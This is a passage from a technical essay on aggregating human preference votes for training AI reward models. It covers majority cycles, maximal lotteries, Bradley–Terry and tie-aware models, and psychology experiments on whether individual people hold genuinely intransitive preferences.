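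Borda can also rank another option above a Condorcet winner. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank A > B > C and three rank C > A > B. A majority prefers C to each of the others, and there is no cycle, but Borda puts A first because all five annotators prefer A to B. This conflict seems to be rare in politics. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reports that 93.4% of Borda winners in the national elections it analyses are also Condorcet winners.

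### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other response or lottery beats it on average. It doesn't rank the responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and proposes using it to align language models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) explains that at least one maximal lottery always exists and that linear programming can find one efficiently. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it.

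When the top layer is a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the running example, A gets a weight of 0.30 (the margin of B over C), B gets 0.10 and C gets 0.40. Dividing by their sum gives 37.5% for A, 12.5% for B and 50% for C. To check this, we can work out the lottery's average margin against each response:

- Against A: 0.125 × (−0.40) + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0
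- Against B: 0.375 × 0.40 + 0.50 × (−0.30) = 0
- Against C: 0.375 × (−0.10) + 0.125 × 0.30 = 0
- Against D: 0.60

No response beats the lottery, so no mixture of responses can beat it either.

An even mix of A, B and C fails this test. Annotators would prefer A to a response drawn from the even mix 55% of the time, the average of 50% against A itself, 70% against B and 45% against C. The tie is therefore not neutral between the three, even if the trained model produces them equally often.

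Tied rewards don't guarantee an even mix, either. As Halpern and colleagues describe the standard training method, a response's final probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If A, B and C have equal rewards, training doesn't change their relative frequencies. If the starting model produced B ten times as often as A, a fully optimized model would do the same, although 70% of annotators prefer A to B.

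In the example with four responses, the maximal lottery chooses A, B and C with probability one third each and never chooses D. Liu and colleagues prove that a maximal lottery never chooses a response from outside the top layer, and they use an almost identical example to show that it may never choose some of the responses in that layer.

The lottery's probabilities do not measure quality or support. C gets the highest probability in the running example, although Kemeny, ranked pairs and Borda all put it third. Leaving D aside, 45 of the 100 annotators rank A first, 30 rank B first and 25 rank C first, so the lottery does not represent the camps in proportion to their size. Liu and colleagues value such lotteries because they preserve minority preferences, but they no longer do so when one response beats all the others, even by 51% to 49%.

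The lottery can also change abruptly. If 51% of annotators preferred C to A, it would choose A about 42% of the time. If 49% did, A would be a Condorcet winner and the lottery would always choose it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* addresses this sensitivity by optimizing for the worst case over a range of plausible user populations. Pásztor and colleagues consider the randomness itself undesirable where people need consistent and reliable answers. Some training methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, nevertheless aim for such lotteries.

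### How likely a majority cycle is

Liu and colleagues prove that scores can agree with every majority exactly when there is no cycle, so it matters how often cycles occur. They also prove that, under either of two assumptions about how annotators rank responses, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

In the impartial culture model, every annotator picks a ranking uniformly at random. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

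A short calculation for three annotators shows why. Three people can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. If we divide a larger set of responses into separate groups of three, each group has its own independent chance of a cycle, so the probability that none has one shrinks exponentially with the number of groups. With 90 responses, there are 30 groups, and the probability that at least one contains a cycle is 82%. The true probability of a cycle is higher, because this calculation ignores every other way of choosing three responses.

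The second assumption, the Luce model, allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds her ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. If all weights stay within a fixed range as the number of responses n grows, the probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely, and with three annotators its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

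These results are about whether at least one cycle exists among many responses, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few. For three responses, they estimate that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle.

Using the theorem as an argument against reward models has a deeper problem. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j is λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population in this model therefore has no cycle, and a reward model can represent its preferences exactly. The cycles arise because only a few people have voted on many responses. Regenwetter et al. distinguish sample from population by asking whether the majorities in the first represent those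 in the second. If the annotators stand in for a larger group of users, the cycles in this model are sampling noise.

Contraction is correct under the impartial culture, where all responses really are tied in the population, but it can be badly wrong under the Luce model with unequal weights. Liu and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that with enough responses a single cycle will usually run through all of them. Contraction would then tie the best response with the worst, even if 90% of the population preferred the best.

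*The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) shows how extreme the first assumption is. For three options and a very large sample, the impartial culture gives a cycle 8.8% of the time. The paper proves that no other population gives a higher figure unless its majorities are intransitive. If the population's majorities are transitive and at least one pair is not evenly split, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the sample grows.

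A small sample can produce a cycle that the population doesn't have. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half rank A, B, C, and the rest divide equally between C, A, B and B, C, A. A narrowly beats C in this population. If that majority is thin enough, a sample of any given size can reverse it almost half the time, and each reversal tends to complete a cycle. Annotation projects that collect a few votes per pair face this risk whenever the majority on one pair is thin.

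Real electorates rarely have cycles. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, which also had a Condorcet winner once they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, only five (0.06%) had a cycle.

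They attribute this to the structure of political opinion. Voters tend to like parties near their own position on a left–right scale, so few rank a centrist party last. In the 2017 Dutch election, two of the three majorities among the leading parties in their analysis had margins of only 8 and 15 respondents out of 938. A cycle was still very unlikely, because only about 5% of respondents held the ranking that would have pushed both majorities in the direction needed for a cycle.

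Real elections also usually have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić found one in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. In 22,309 online polls, most of them far smaller, the share was 74%. Some of the other polls may have had ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two. Across its datasets, 86% of elections have a strict winner and another 8% have an option that ties with some rivals but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so there must be a cycle. For rankings of cities, that last share is 35%.

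Cycles are more likely among annotators comparing AI responses than in national electorates, because each comparison has far fewer voters and no single scale like left and right orders the responses. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how several unrelated criteria can produce cycles by treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test. However, it searched every set of three models and every set of three measures out of six, so a single cycle per subject is easy to find.

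In a closer parallel, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had panels of five professional designers compare four AI-generated designs for each prompt. The individual designers' choices contained no cycles. The paper compares the panels' rankings with random ones on three measures: how far the designers agreed, how decisive the majorities were and how often majority cycles occurred. The designers agreed only moderately, but on each of the nine criteria their rankings differed from random ones on at least two of these measures, so the impartial culture does not describe these panels.

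## What the standard statistical models do with a cycle

The standard statistical models treat each vote as a noisy measurement of quality, whereas voting rules treat it as a settled preference. Under these models, noise can produce cycles even when the responses have a true order. A tie is then an estimate of the responses' relative quality, and we can check whether the votes support it or a different estimate.

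### A hidden value plus noise

Suppose each response has a fixed hidden value r. An annotator who compares A with B perceives r(A) plus a random error and r(B) plus another random error, and chooses whichever total is higher. The chance that she chooses A depends only on the difference in values:

P(A over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)),

where F(x) is the probability that the error on B exceeds the error on A by less than x. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews the models of this form. They differ in the shape of the errors.

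- Normal errors give the Thurstone model of 1927, in which F is the cumulative normal curve.
- Gumbel errors, which follow a skewed curve used for the largest of many random quantities, give the Bradley–Terry model. The difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve.
- The Plackett–Luce model, called the Luce model above, covers whole rankings. It draws one Gumbel error per response and sorts the totals, so the chance of the ranking A, B, C is

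P(A, B, C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C)).

According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models usually fit data almost equally well.

The errors may be slips that change from one comparison to the next, in which case a single annotator can produce a cycle. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, instead give each annotator a fixed bias towards each response, so each person's choices are perfectly consistent and cycles appear only when different people judge different pairs. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, so a developer cannot tell from a good fit whether annotators slipped or disagreed.

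### How many cycles noise produces

Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each comparison independently comes out wrong with probability e. There are two possible cycles. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A needs one error and has probability (1 − e)²e. The opposite cycle needs two errors and has probability e²(1 − e). Together they come to

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

This is 9% at an error rate of 0.1, 23% at 0.35 and 25% when every choice is a coin flip.

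Two annotators who err independently with probability e disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so by the formula the expected share of cycles is half their rate of disagreement. The InstructGPT annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If all their disagreements came from such errors, and all pairs were equally hard, about 13.5% of triples judged one pair at a time would form cycles.

Equal error rates across pairs are a crude assumption, because people seldom confuse the best response with the worst. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models allow for this. The table below assumes that annotators choose correctly 90% of the time between A and B and between B and C. It shows how often each model implies they would choose correctly between A and C.

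| Model | A chosen over C | Cycle with one error | Cycle with two errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 90% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 98.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Thurstone | 99.5% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

A dataset in which 5% of triples are cyclic therefore has fewer cycles than the first model predicts and more than twice as many as the second predicts. The number of these cycles, also called circular triads, is an old measure of inconsistency, which *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) credits to Kendall and Smith.

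Under Bradley–Terry, cycles also concentrate among responses of similar quality. Suppose nine responses are equally spaced in quality, and annotators prefer the better of two neighbours 70% of the time. Three consecutive responses then form a cycle 15% of the time, but the best, middle and worst do so only 0.2% of the time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that with equal spacing, the expected number of three-way cycles grows in proportion to the number of responses, n. The number of triples grows as n³, so the share that are cyclic falls as 1/n². A low cyclic share in a large set is therefore weak evidence that the individual comparisons were reliable.

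### When a tie is the right estimate

The case for contraction is strongest when each pair has one vote, all votes have the same error rate, and there is no other information. Suppose the votes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and all six orders were equally likely before the votes. The orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each require one error to explain the cycle, while the other three require two. At an error rate of 0.1, each of the first three has a probability of 30%, and each of the others has 3.3%. All three responses then have the same expected position, so there is no reason to score one above another.

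A is better than B with probability 63%, and the same holds for B over C and for C over A. Scores cannot express all three preferences, so a tie is the fairest compromise. The tie does not mean that the responses are equal, since the model assumes a strict order.

Hamilton and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, whatever the scores, and that this property is enough to derive the model. The direction of a cycle is therefore no evidence about the order of the items, and the cycle is most probable when their scores are equal.

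This has a surprising consequence for training. The loss for one vote for A over B can be written as

−log P(A over B) = (loss of a tied pair) − ½(r(A) − r(B)),

where the tied pair has a target of one half. If we add up the votes A over B, B over C and C over A, the score differences cancel and only the three tied losses remain. A developer who contracts this cycle and trains on targets of one half gets exactly the same total loss as one who leaves the cycle alone. Deleting the cycle does change the loss, because the votes no longer pull the three scores together.

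Contraction with half targets can therefore affect a Bradley–Terry reward model only when the data contain more than a bare cycle, and then it removes evidence. Suppose three annotators vote on each pair. All three prefer A to B, all three prefer B to C, and two of them prefer C to A. If all votes have the same error rate, the most likely order is the one that agrees with the most votes, which is the order Kemeny's rule picks. The order A, B, C agrees with seven of the nine votes, and no other order agrees with more than five. At an error rate of 0.1, A, B, C has a probability of 97%, but contraction still treats A, B and C as tied.

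Contraction fails for a different reason in the earlier example of nine responses, where the worst beat the best. The cycle from 1 through 9 and back to 1 uses nine of the 36 comparisons, and their score differences cancel. The other 27 comparisons are all correct, but contraction replaces them with ties as well. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the raw votes keeps those 27 comparisons and returns the same order as Hodge decomposition.

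### Fitting the running example

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that each response's expected number of wins at the fitted scores must equal its actual number of wins. If annotators have compared all pairs equally often, a response with a higher score has more expected wins, so the model ranks responses by total win share, which is also the Borda order. In the running example, the totals are 1.95 for A, 1.75 for B, 1.70 for C and 0.60 for D.

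Solving the equations with D fixed at zero gives scores of 1.56 for A, 1.33 for B and 1.28 for C. Raw votes thus keep an order that contraction removes. The fit within the cycle is poor, however:

| Comparison | Observed | Bradley–Terry fit | After contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 55.5% | 50% |
| B over C | 65% | 51.4% | 50% |
| C over A | 55% | 43.1% | 50% |
| A over D | 80% | 82.6% | 80% |
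| B over D | 80% | 79.2% | 80% |
| C over D | 80% | 78.2% | 80% |

Like a tie, the fitted model loses most of the information in the cycle. It differs from a tie only in giving A a small lead, which puts A ahead of C even though the majority preferred C.

Whether that lead can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of votes. With 100 independent votes per pair, a likelihood-ratio test does not reject equal scores for A, B and C (p ≈ 0.15), but a similar test rejects the Bradley–Terry model (p < 0.0001). At that sample size, a developer who must use scores could justify giving all three the same score, but not claiming that annotators are indifferent between A and B, since they voted 70 to 30. With 1,000 votes per pair and the same percentages, the first test also rejects equal scores.

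The failure of Bradley–Terry also does not prove that the population has a cycle. The model fails because it predicts from the other two results that about 81% will choose A over C. If people at large were evenly split between A and C, the model would still fail, even though there would be no cycle.

Fitted scores can contradict a majority even in data without a cycle. Cattelan analyses the choices of 303 Vienna students among six universities for a semester abroad. St. Gallen was preferred to Barcelona by 144 students to 134, but Barcelona's fitted score is slightly higher (0.333 against 0.325) because of its results against the other four. The gap is well within the margin of error.

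### Why the order depends on which pairs were compared

The simple rule about win shares needs equal numbers of comparisons. Pásztor and colleagues point out that when a population has a majority cycle, the fitted reward depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain. If we set D aside in the running example and leave out one pair, each response can come first:

| Missing pair | Fitted order |
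|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

Unequal numbers of votes have the same effect. Suppose all six pairs are present, but the developer collects k times as many votes on C and A as on any other pair, with the percentages unchanged. A and C get equal scores when k is 3.5. If k is larger, C takes first place from A, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

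This is a point in favour of contraction, which gives the same tied class regardless of how many votes are behind each majority. Contraction loses this advantage when a pair is missing, because the cycle cannot be detected and so cannot be contracted.

The result of contraction depends on whether an arrow represents a single vote or a majority. Hamilton and colleagues note that classical Bradley–Terry estimation gives finite scores only if, however the items are divided into two groups, at least one vote favors a member of the second group over a member of the first. Otherwise training can always improve the fit by pushing the groups' scores further apart. If we draw an arrow for every vote, this condition means that all the items form one strongly connected component, which contraction would merge into a single tie. The running example meets the condition because 20% of annotators prefer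 D to each of the others, so contracting the graph of individual votes instead of the graph of majorities would tie all four responses, including D.

Reward models avoid this requirement because they do not estimate each score separately. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare language models, which collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared with one other, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. The reward model predicts scores from the text, using what it has learned from similar responses elsewhere in the data. If those responses suggest that A is better than C, a target of one half counteracts that evidence.

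### Ties that annotators state

The two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties work in different ways. Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α, so that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − α)),

and the probability left over after both possible wins is the probability of a tie. Glenn and David had done the same for the Thurstone model in 1960. Davidson (1970) gives the three outcomes probabilities in proportion to e^r(A) for A, e^r(B) for B and 2ν e^((r(A) + r(B))/2) for a tie. The parameter ν controls how common ties are.

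*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* sets both parameters so that equal responses tie half the time. With a lead of 1.39 for A, the models then predict:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 80% | – | 20% |
| Rao–Kupper | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Davidson | 44% | 44% | 11% |

Davidson's model keeps the odds of four to one between the two winners, and Rao and Kupper's does not.

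In both models, a stated tie is evidence that the scores are close. Arena data mostly support this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that the tie rate rises as the margin between two language models shrinks, with a correlation of −0.575, and reaches a median of 21.1% among closely matched pairs. But ties also depend on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 arena queries and found draws 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective. The paper suggests this is because almost any language model can answer the easiest queries, and the objective ones have a single exact answer.

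A tie inferred from a cycle is a different kind of evidence from a stated tie. An annotator who states a tie saw no difference worth reporting, while an annotator whose choices form a cycle reported a difference three times. With the parameters above, three equal responses produce three stated ties 12.5% of the time and a cycle 3% of the time. If a developer relabels cycles as ties and then fits one of these models, the estimated threshold will be too high, making annotators appear less discerning than they are.

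Stated ties also need not chain together. The Rao–Kupper threshold can produce the semiorder pattern described earlier, which contraction cannot.

The inference is more plausible when the interface has no tie option. Annotators who see no difference must choose anyway, and Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that they choose at random. They prove that a plain Bradley–Terry model then underestimates differences in quality without reversing them. With the Rao–Kupper parameter above, a true lead of 1.39 would shrink to 1.08. Forced choices can also produce cycles, and contracting these cycles recovers genuine ties. However, random choices between each pair of three equally good responses form a cycle only a quarter of the time. The rest look like clean rankings, so contraction would miss most hidden ties.

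### What training on ties has achieved

Recent experiments have built these models into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit score for a response is the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for that response to the starting model's.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* sampled 32 translations of each sentence in its translation experiments and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better translation marked as the winner, made the translations worse. Adding them to the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions did not make the translations worse and kept the model closer to its starting point. On new sentences, ordinary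 DPO trained on clear pairs recognised only 33% of ties under the Rao–Kupper rule. The Rao–Kupper version recognised 72%, but its accuracy on clear pairs was 75%, against 87% for ordinary DPO.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, tested a similar method with ties making up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. They counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. On MT Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, their method beat DPO with the Mistral model at every level. But the largest gain came with no ties (6.74 against 6.46), and both methods got worse as ties were added, so most of the advantage must come from the threshold, which requires a clearer lead for the winner, rather than from information in the ties. Their results on human votes from the arena are better evidence that ties carry useful information. When 17% of the training pairs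 were ties stated by users, their method's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%.

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no ties labeled by humans, so they used two language models to find them in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. One model marked 847 pairs as tied and the other marked 3,553. Training with ties as a possible outcome beat ordinary DPO only when ties made up a large part of the data.

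Researchers have also applied the idea to video generation. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a plain Bradley–Terry reward model often gives tied videos clearly different scores, while a tie-aware model gives them similar scores. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss. *SoliReward* (2025) creates ties by pairing good videos with one another, which draws their scores together, but warns that wrongly labelling a pair as tied makes the reward model less able to tell videos apart. A developer who merges cycles into ties runs the same risk, and none of these experiments tested ties inferred from cycles.

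Graded labels are an alternative to a separate tie outcome. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) trains directly on answers such as "slightly better", which it treats as a probability, for example 70%, that one response is better. A tie is then a label of 50%, and a developer can keep the different strengths of the three preferences in a cycle.

### Rankings, correlated values and mixed populations

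The Plackett–Luce model assumes that annotators give full rankings, which hide any cycles they would produce in separate comparisons. For single pairs, the model makes the same predictions as the Bradley–Terry model. Under both models, separate pairwise judgments of three equally good responses form a cycle a quarter of the time.

All the models so far satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they choose A over C at least half the time. Unless some pairs are exactly tied, cycles in the sample are therefore due to sampling error and become less likely as votes accumulate.

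One reason to doubt the condition is that one person's judgments are rarely independent. Cattelan reviews models in which the same judge's comparisons are correlated. If the perceived values follow a joint normal distribution, however, correlation alone does not stop the majorities from following the means, because the response with the higher mean still wins at least half the time.

Other distributions can break the condition. Suppose the perceived value of each response varies independently among three equally likely levels:

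- A: 2, 4 or 9
- B: 1, 6 or 8
- C: 3, 5 or 7

A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, so more votes would only confirm the cycle. All three responses have an average value of 5, so a tie would reflect their average quality but misstate every pairwise comparison.

A mixture of people with strict rankings can have the same effect, as in the running example. A model with a single set of scores and independent errors treats the majority for C over A as noise, however many people vote.

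## Experiments that separate slips from genuine intransitivity

One round of choices cannot show whether a person's cycle is a slip, so psychologists have asked people to make the same choices many times. Most of these experiments use gambles because experimenters can set their properties exactly and pay people according to what they choose.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles on purpose. He started from a rule that an employer might sensibly follow, which is to hire the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQs differ by three points or less, and in that case to treat the gap as unreliable and hire the more experienced one. Suppose applicants are lined up so that each is slightly more intelligent and slightly less experienced than the one before, and the first and last differ by more than three points. The employer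 then prefers the earlier applicant in every neighbouring pair, but prefers the last applicant to the first. The InstructGPT instructions described earlier can produce a cycle in much the same way.

Tversky built five gambles to match this rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
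| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to disregard. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning between a and e.

He tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who did this in a preliminary session. They returned once a week for five weeks and faced each of the ten pairs 20 times in total, mixed with other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

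Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another explained that he took the higher prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

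Tversky points out that selecting the students does not affect whether a given student has a cycle. But the selection does affect estimates of how common cycles are, and so does the choice of gambles. In a short test with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were twice as far apart.

Researchers have also disagreed about how many of Tversky's eight students significantly violated transitivity. Tversky counted five. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that his test was invalid for a condition made up of inequalities, and their corrected test found only one. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used more accurate methods on the same data and found three.

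### A person who varies among transitive orders

A significant violation can also occur when a person has a transitive order every time she chooses, but not always the same one. If she switches evenly among the three rankings in Condorcet's example, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, which are the same proportions as in his group. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking.

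Such a person must satisfy the triangle inequality:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Any strict order agrees with one or two of these three preferences, so the average number of agreements across orders must lie between one and two. In the running example, the sum is 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.55 = 1.90, which is within this range because a mix of transitive rankings can produce all three percentages.

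The Tversky student described above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These add up to 2.15, which is above the limit, but with 20 choices per pair the excess could easily be chance (p = 0.34). According to Ranyard and colleagues, two of Tversky's eight students violated the inequality significantly.

Ranyard and colleagues also fitted a model that allows cycles, in which the strength of preference depends on how many steps apart two gambles are. For the same student, the strength in favour of the larger prize is 2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps), which the logistic formula turns into a probability. The model predicts that he takes the larger prize 82% of the time when the gambles are neighbours and 20% of the time when they are a and e. With only two parameters, it reproduces a pattern that no set of scores can. For four of the eight students, the evidence strongly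 favoured this model over every transitive model tested. For a fifth, it strongly favoured a related model in which the preference switches at a threshold.

The triangle inequality can fail to detect a genuine cycle. Someone with a settled cycle who errs one time in three also produces three proportions of two thirds, so she passes. Transitive preferences can also violate the inequality. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person who always ranks A above B above C, but errs 5% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25% of the time on A and C. Her total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which exceeds 2.

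### Repeating each choice to measure error

Choice percentages don't show which answers a person gave together. They are identical for the person who switches among three orders and the person who has a settled cycle but errs a third of the time. If the first person keeps one order for a whole session, she never gives all three answers of the cycle in that session. The second person gives all three in (2/3)³, or about 30%, of sessions.

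The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses these combinations of answers. The experimenter asks each question at least twice in a session and assumes that the person's true preferences don't change during the session. The model estimates her error rate from how often her two answers to a question differ, using the earlier formula for two annotators who disagree. Each pair can have its own error rate. The model then estimates how many people hold each of the eight possible sets of preferences over three pairs. Two of these eight sets are cycles.

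Repeating the comparisons helps separate slips from genuine intransitivity because a cycle caused by a slip seldom occurs twice. At an error rate of 10%, a person with the true order A, B, C answers A over B, B over C and C over A 8.1% of the time, but twice in a row only 0.7% of the time. A person whose true preferences form that cycle gives those answers 73% of the time, and twice in a row 53% of the time.

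Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, applied the model to 100 people and these gambles:

- A: a 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14 and 5% of $12
- B: a 90% chance of $96 and 10% of $12
- C: an 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90 and 10% of $12

Gamble A is better than gamble B, and B is better than gamble C, by any sensible standard, yet people tend to choose C over A. If they noticed the better gamble only in the two simpler comparisons, A against B and B against C, their choices would form a cycle.

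The experiment used two versions of each question. In the first round, 13 people gave the predicted cycle on one version and 17 on the other, but only three gave it on both. The model's estimate of the share of people who truly had this cycle was 8% (95% interval 0% to 21%). By the last round, the estimate was 0% (0% to 5%). Only one person showed clear evidence of the cycle when analysed individually.

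People also learned during the experiment. The most common order changed from C, A, B in the first round to A, B, C in the last. Pooling percentages over the whole experiment would mix the two orders, which is one of Birnbaum's main objections to tests such as the triangle inequality.

Birnbaum's later *Dominance and transitivity* (2023) had 220 people judge each choice four times and found about 3% violations of transitivity. The rate was higher for gambles that form a circle in which each is more likely to beat the next than to lose to it, like the three-level example in the last section. Birnbaum's *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) presented each of these choices 60 times over 30 sessions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that seven of the 22 participants showed intransitive patterns at least part of the time. The true-and-error model therefore detects intransitive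 people when the options encourage a rule that produces cycles.

### How response times can reveal a preference

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues wanted a test that would not depend on any particular model of error. Choices alone cannot provide one, because they don't show how strong each preference is. Suppose a person prefers A with a strength of 1 on 60% of occasions, and B with a strength of 2 on the other 40%. She usually chooses A, but her average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which favours B.

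Response times contain information about the strength of each pull. People decide more slowly, and make more mistakes, when two options are close in value, a finding that psychologists have repeated since the late nineteenth century. The method uses this in four steps:

1. Each pair has an underlying strength of preference, positive if the person prefers A and negative if she prefers B. It need not be a difference between two scores, so cycles are possible.
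2. On each occasion, a random error shifts the strength up or down. The errors average zero but can otherwise have almost any distribution. She chooses A if the result is positive and B if it is negative.
3. The further the result is from zero, the faster she chooses.
4. The choices she makes within a given time limit are therefore those with a strong enough pull in either direction. If A is ahead at every time limit, strong pulls towards A are more common than equally strong pulls towards B, whatever strength we require. The average pull then favours A, and because the errors average zero, so does her underlying preference.

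The data reveal that she likes A at least as much as B if, for every time t,

P(A over B) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B over A) × F_B(t),

where F_A(t) is the share of her A choices that took no longer than t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. If the left side is larger for some t, the preference is strict. Suppose two people each choose A 12 times out of 20:

| Choices made within | First person: A, B | Second person: A, B |
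|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5, 2 | 2, 5 |
| 2 seconds | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |
| Any time | 12, 8 | 12, 8 |

If the condition also holds at the times between these rows, we can infer that the first person prefers A. We can't infer the second person's preference from her data, because B is ahead among her fastest choices.

A revealed violation is a preference cycle in which every link passes this test and at least one link is strict. If any link fails, the cycle remains undecided. Under these assumptions, switching among transitive orders cannot explain a revealed violation, because it would make each average strength a difference between two average scores, and such differences cannot form a cycle.

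### Violations in two datasets

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 people made choices under four conditions, which varied how the gambles were drawn and whether there was a four-second time limit. In the second, 30 people made choices in a brain scanner. A possible cycle here means any closed chain of gambles, regardless of which gamble the person prefers in each pair.

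| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 960 | 200 |
| Repeats of each pair | 48 (12 per condition) | 20 |
| Choices with a revealed preference | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Possible cycles with every link revealed | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Violations among those | 19.24% | 13.83% |

These are averages over people. Individual violation rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from 0% to 50% in the second. In the most frequent violations, which resembled Tversky's, people accepted a series of small trade-offs between prize and probability, then reversed them all in one large trade-off.

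Undecided cycles may also be genuine, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat the violations they found as a lower bound. The 2023 version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* adds that a link may fail the test because the person has no preference between its two options, in which case the options are incomparable.

### Sample size and other doubts

The paper calls its evidence conclusive, but the theorem is about exact choice probabilities and exact response-time distributions, while the data contain 20 or 48 choices per pair. The basic procedure estimates the curves and checks whether one stays above the other, but does not test whether that result could be due to chance.

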